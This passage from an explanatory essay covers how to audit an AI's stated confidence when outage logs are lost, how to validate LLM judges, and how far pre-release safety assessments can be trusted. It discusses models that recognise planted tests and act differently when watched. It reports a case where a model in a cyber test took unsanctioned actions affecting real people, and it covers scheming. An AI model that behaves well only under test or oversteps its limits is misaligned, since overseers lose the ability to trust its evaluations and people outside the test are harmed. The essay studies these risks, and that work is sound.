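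The overseer then restores the logs and scores the answers the AI has already given. Small samples are enough to catch gross overconfidence. Suppose the AI claimed 90% confidence on 20 of the outages without logs and was right about 14. If it really had a 90% chance of being right on each, it would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Distinguishing 70% accuracy from 75% takes more than 300 outages.

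Restored logs also expose invented details. If the AI reported a database timeout just before the crash and the log contains no timeout, the AI made it up, even if it named the right change.

### Models that recognise the test

A model could pass these checks and still guess about real cases if it can distinguish planted outages from real ones. For example, a script that deletes logs for an audit might leave an empty folder, while the live system overwrites old logs with new ones. A model that had learned this difference could output 70% when the folder is empty and 99% when the log has been overwritten.

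The overseer can check whether the AI treats planted outages differently from real ones, even without knowing what caused any of the real outages with lost logs. One way is to train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart using only the files the AI sees. If the classifier succeeds, the AI probably could too. A more direct way is to compare the AI's confidence on the two groups. If the evidence is equally strong in both but the AI averages 70% on the planted outages and 95% on the real ones, its good audit result is weak evidence of how it handles the real ones.

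Researchers have run into this problem when testing AI models for misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware that they were being tested. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, so repeating it can't settle the disagreement.

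### Reporting accuracy when some labels can never exist

Suppose the AI names the right cause in 570 of the 600 outages with surviving logs. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is

(570 + k) / 1,000,

where k is the number of right answers among the other 400. Since k could be anything from 0 to 400, the accuracy lies between 57% and 97%. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification. It starts with every value the data allow, then shows how far each added assumption narrows the range.

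The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the causes are missing. Unlike an ordinary margin of error, it wouldn't shrink if the overseer collected ten times as many outages with logs missing for the same share.

| Assumption about the 400 lost-log outages | Overall accuracy | What would make the assumption wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57–97% | Nothing |
| The AI is right at most 70% of the time | 57–85% | The AI read some of the logs before they disappeared |
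| The AI is right between 50% and 70% of the time | 77–85% | A false belief makes the AI worse than a coin toss |
| The AI does as well as on 200 planted outages, where it was right about 140 | 82–88% | The planted outages are easier, or the AI recognises them |
| The AI does as well as on outages with logs | 95% | Losing the log makes the cause harder to identify |

The 82–88% range allows for chance in both the planted and the real outages. A company that leaves out the 400 and reports 95% as its overall accuracy makes the last assumption, perhaps without noticing. That assumption is clearly false here, and 95% is well above the range's upper limit of 88%. Manski's law of decreasing credibility holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable.

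The overseer can also use the answers themselves. If the AI names the favoured change in 350 of the 400 outages and the other change in 50, and it has no extra information, it should be right in about 260 of them (350 × 0.7 + 50 × 0.3). Its overall accuracy would then be about 83%.

Two AIs can be easier to compare than to score separately. Suppose a second AI gets 580 of the 600 right, so its accuracy is between 58% and 98%, a range that almost entirely overlaps with the first AI's. If both AIs name the same change in 380 of the lost-log outages, they are both right or both wrong on each of those, and their scores can differ only on the remaining 20. The second AI is 10 answers ahead on the 600, so its overall lead is between 10 − 20 = −10 and 10 + 20 = 30 answers, or −1 to +3 percentage points. If they disagreed on fewer than 10, the second AI would be ahead whatever the true causes were.

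### Checking an automated judge

An overseer with thousands of reports to grade may use a language model as a judge, but the judge also needs checking. Usually, several people rate each item, someone combines their ratings into a single "gold label", and the overseer picks the judge that matches those labels most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that this method can select a poor judge when more than one rating is reasonable.

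Suppose 40% of people think "toxic" is the only reasonable rating for an online comment, 40% think "not toxic" is, and 20% think either would do. If everyone has to choose one, the share choosing "toxic" could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how the last group chooses. A website that removes comments when at least half of raters call them toxic might keep or remove this one. A language model may choose differently from people when either rating would do. It can then disagree with the gold label even if it agrees with people about which ratings are reasonable.

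Guerdan's team used five commercial language models as judges to rate text for toxicity. The judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable rating. This result comes from one dataset and one kind of rating, and the researchers assume that all raters make mistakes at the same rate. Their simple remedy is to let raters mark every option they find reasonable, or choose "maybe" when both answers apply. The team also compares judges by the decisions that follow from their ratings, such as which texts a filter would block.

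An outage has only one cause, so an engineer who marks both changes is expressing uncertainty. Recording that uncertainty is still better than forcing a choice. If engineers had to mark each report right or wrong, they might approve every report that named the favoured change. The judge that best matched their marks would then reward certainty about all 400 lost-log outages.

### Choosing what to do about an outage

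After an outage with a lost log, both suspect changes may still be running, and engineers have to decide whether to remove one or both. Suppose the faulty change will cause another outage costing $100,000 if it stays, and removing the harmless change costs $20,000 in lost features. Removing the faulty change costs nothing extra, because it would have to go anyway.

| Action | Cost if the favoured change was at fault (70%) | Cost if the other change was at fault (30%) | Average cost |
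|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both running | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Remove the favoured change | $0 | $120,000 | $36,000 |
| Remove the other change | $120,000 | $0 | $84,000 |
| Remove both | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Removing both is cheapest, even though one of them is certainly harmless. If p is the probability that the favoured change was at fault, removing only that change costs $120,000 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than $20,000 only when p is above 5/6 (about 83%).

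Overconfidence would therefore lead the engineers to the wrong decision even if the AI named the more likely change. If they believed the AI's stated confidence of 99%, they would expect removing only that change to cost $1,200 on average, when it would actually cost $36,000. Over 400 outages, they would lose $6.4 million more than if they had removed both changes each time.

Engineers could also get more evidence by rerunning the favoured change on a copy of the system. As before, theCRASH rate would be 90% if that change was at fault and 20% if not. If the copy crashes, they should remove only the favoured change. Otherwise, they should still remove both. This lowers the average cost from $20,000 to $13,400, so the rerun is worth up to $6,600. Engineers who believed the AI's 99% figure would see no point in the rerun, because they would still be about 93% sure of the favoured change if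 the copy didn't crash, and so would remove only that change either way.

The engineers may not trust the 70% figure. If the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 85%, removing only the favoured change costs between $18,000 and $60,000 on average, while removing both always costs $20,000. So removing both is at most $2,000 worse on average and could be as much as $40,000 better.

The company can remove both changes by default, unless a team shows that the other team's change is more than 83% likely to be at fault. Many of these disputes will never get an answer, so the default will often determine the outcome. Removing both also gives the team behind the harmless change a reason to preserve its logs. If changes stayed in until someone proved them faulty, the team behind a faulty change would benefit from losing its logs.

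In this example, a surviving log would save $20,000 per outage, because engineers could remove just the faulty change. If logs are lost in 400 outages a year, preserving them is worth up to $8 million a year. It also helps to record how an AI makes its decisions. Solozobov gives the example of a payment that a model scores at 0.72 for fraud risk, just below the 0.75 that would trigger a review. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an auditor needs the score, the threshold and the rules that applied to work out whether the error lay in the model or the threshold. Such records can show that a person overrode the model, but not whether that person gave the case any thought.

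Refusing to decide isn't really possible here, because doing nothing leaves both changes running, which is the most expensive option. Refusing makes more sense when the decision is whom to blame. A manager who disciplined whoever wrote the favoured change after each of the 400 outages would be wrong about 120 times, and the manager doesn't have to blame anyone.

### Deciding whether a new model is safe

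AI developers face a much more serious decision of this kind when they release a new model. Nobody can safely put the model in a position to cause a catastrophe to see what it does, so developers rely on indirect tests. Bowkis and colleagues consider what may happen as AI agents take over more of this research, which aims to produce an overall estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The researchers argue that this safety assessment could be badly overconfident even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

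One reason is that the research involves "fuzzy" judgements, which have no clear criteria for success, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next large one. People can be systematically wrong about such questions, and an agent trained on their approval learns to make the mistakes they don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

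The assessment can also be wrong when every individual study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share a hidden assumption. To see how much this could matter, suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest model passes 90% of the time and a scheming one 30% of the time, and the model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the odds of scheming fall from 0.25 to

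0.25 × (1/3)¹⁰,

or about 1 in 236,000. Now suppose all ten tests depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming model passes as often as an honest one. The odds are then

0.25 × [0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1] ≈ 0.025,

which is a probability of about 2.4%, or 1 in 41. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

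Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to share more of them, because copies of a model have the same weights and training. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but here they might be discovered only after a dangerous model was in use. Scalable oversight doesn't yet solve this, because protocols such as debate have no satisfactory way to combine probabilities that depend on one another. One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. Another agent would then test the condensed version by using it to predict the original conclusions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these problems could occur, but they don't measure how often they do.

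Safety assessments already have to combine evidence in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and the results of alignment tests. Each supporting claim is weaker, at "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion seems to depend on these claims not all failing together. Models that recognise tests could undermine both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges that such recognition may be more common than it believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

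METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions.

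The doubt about Anthropic's methods is serious, because a method that would give a "low" result in almost any case provides little evidence that the risk is low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the method gives a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A "low" result then reduces the chance of high risk only to 17%. Assessors could measure this weakness by including models that researchers had secretly made misaligned and counting how many the method detected.

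Evidence from actual use helps, but developers don't have it yet when they decide whether to release a model. In its March review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Relying on limited capabilities is like removing both suspect changes, because the decision is acceptable whichever answer is true. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe to release in that respect whether or not it is aligned. But this argument gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models' ability to automate research had been low in July, but found it plausible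 that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders can't judge without seeing it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. It therefore matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. If a developer may release a model until outsiders prove it dangerous, missing evidence favours release, and the developer holds most of the evidence. If the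 developer must show that the model is safe enough, missing evidence delays release. That could hold back useful, harmless models, but it gives the developer a reason to collect better evidence and let others examine it.
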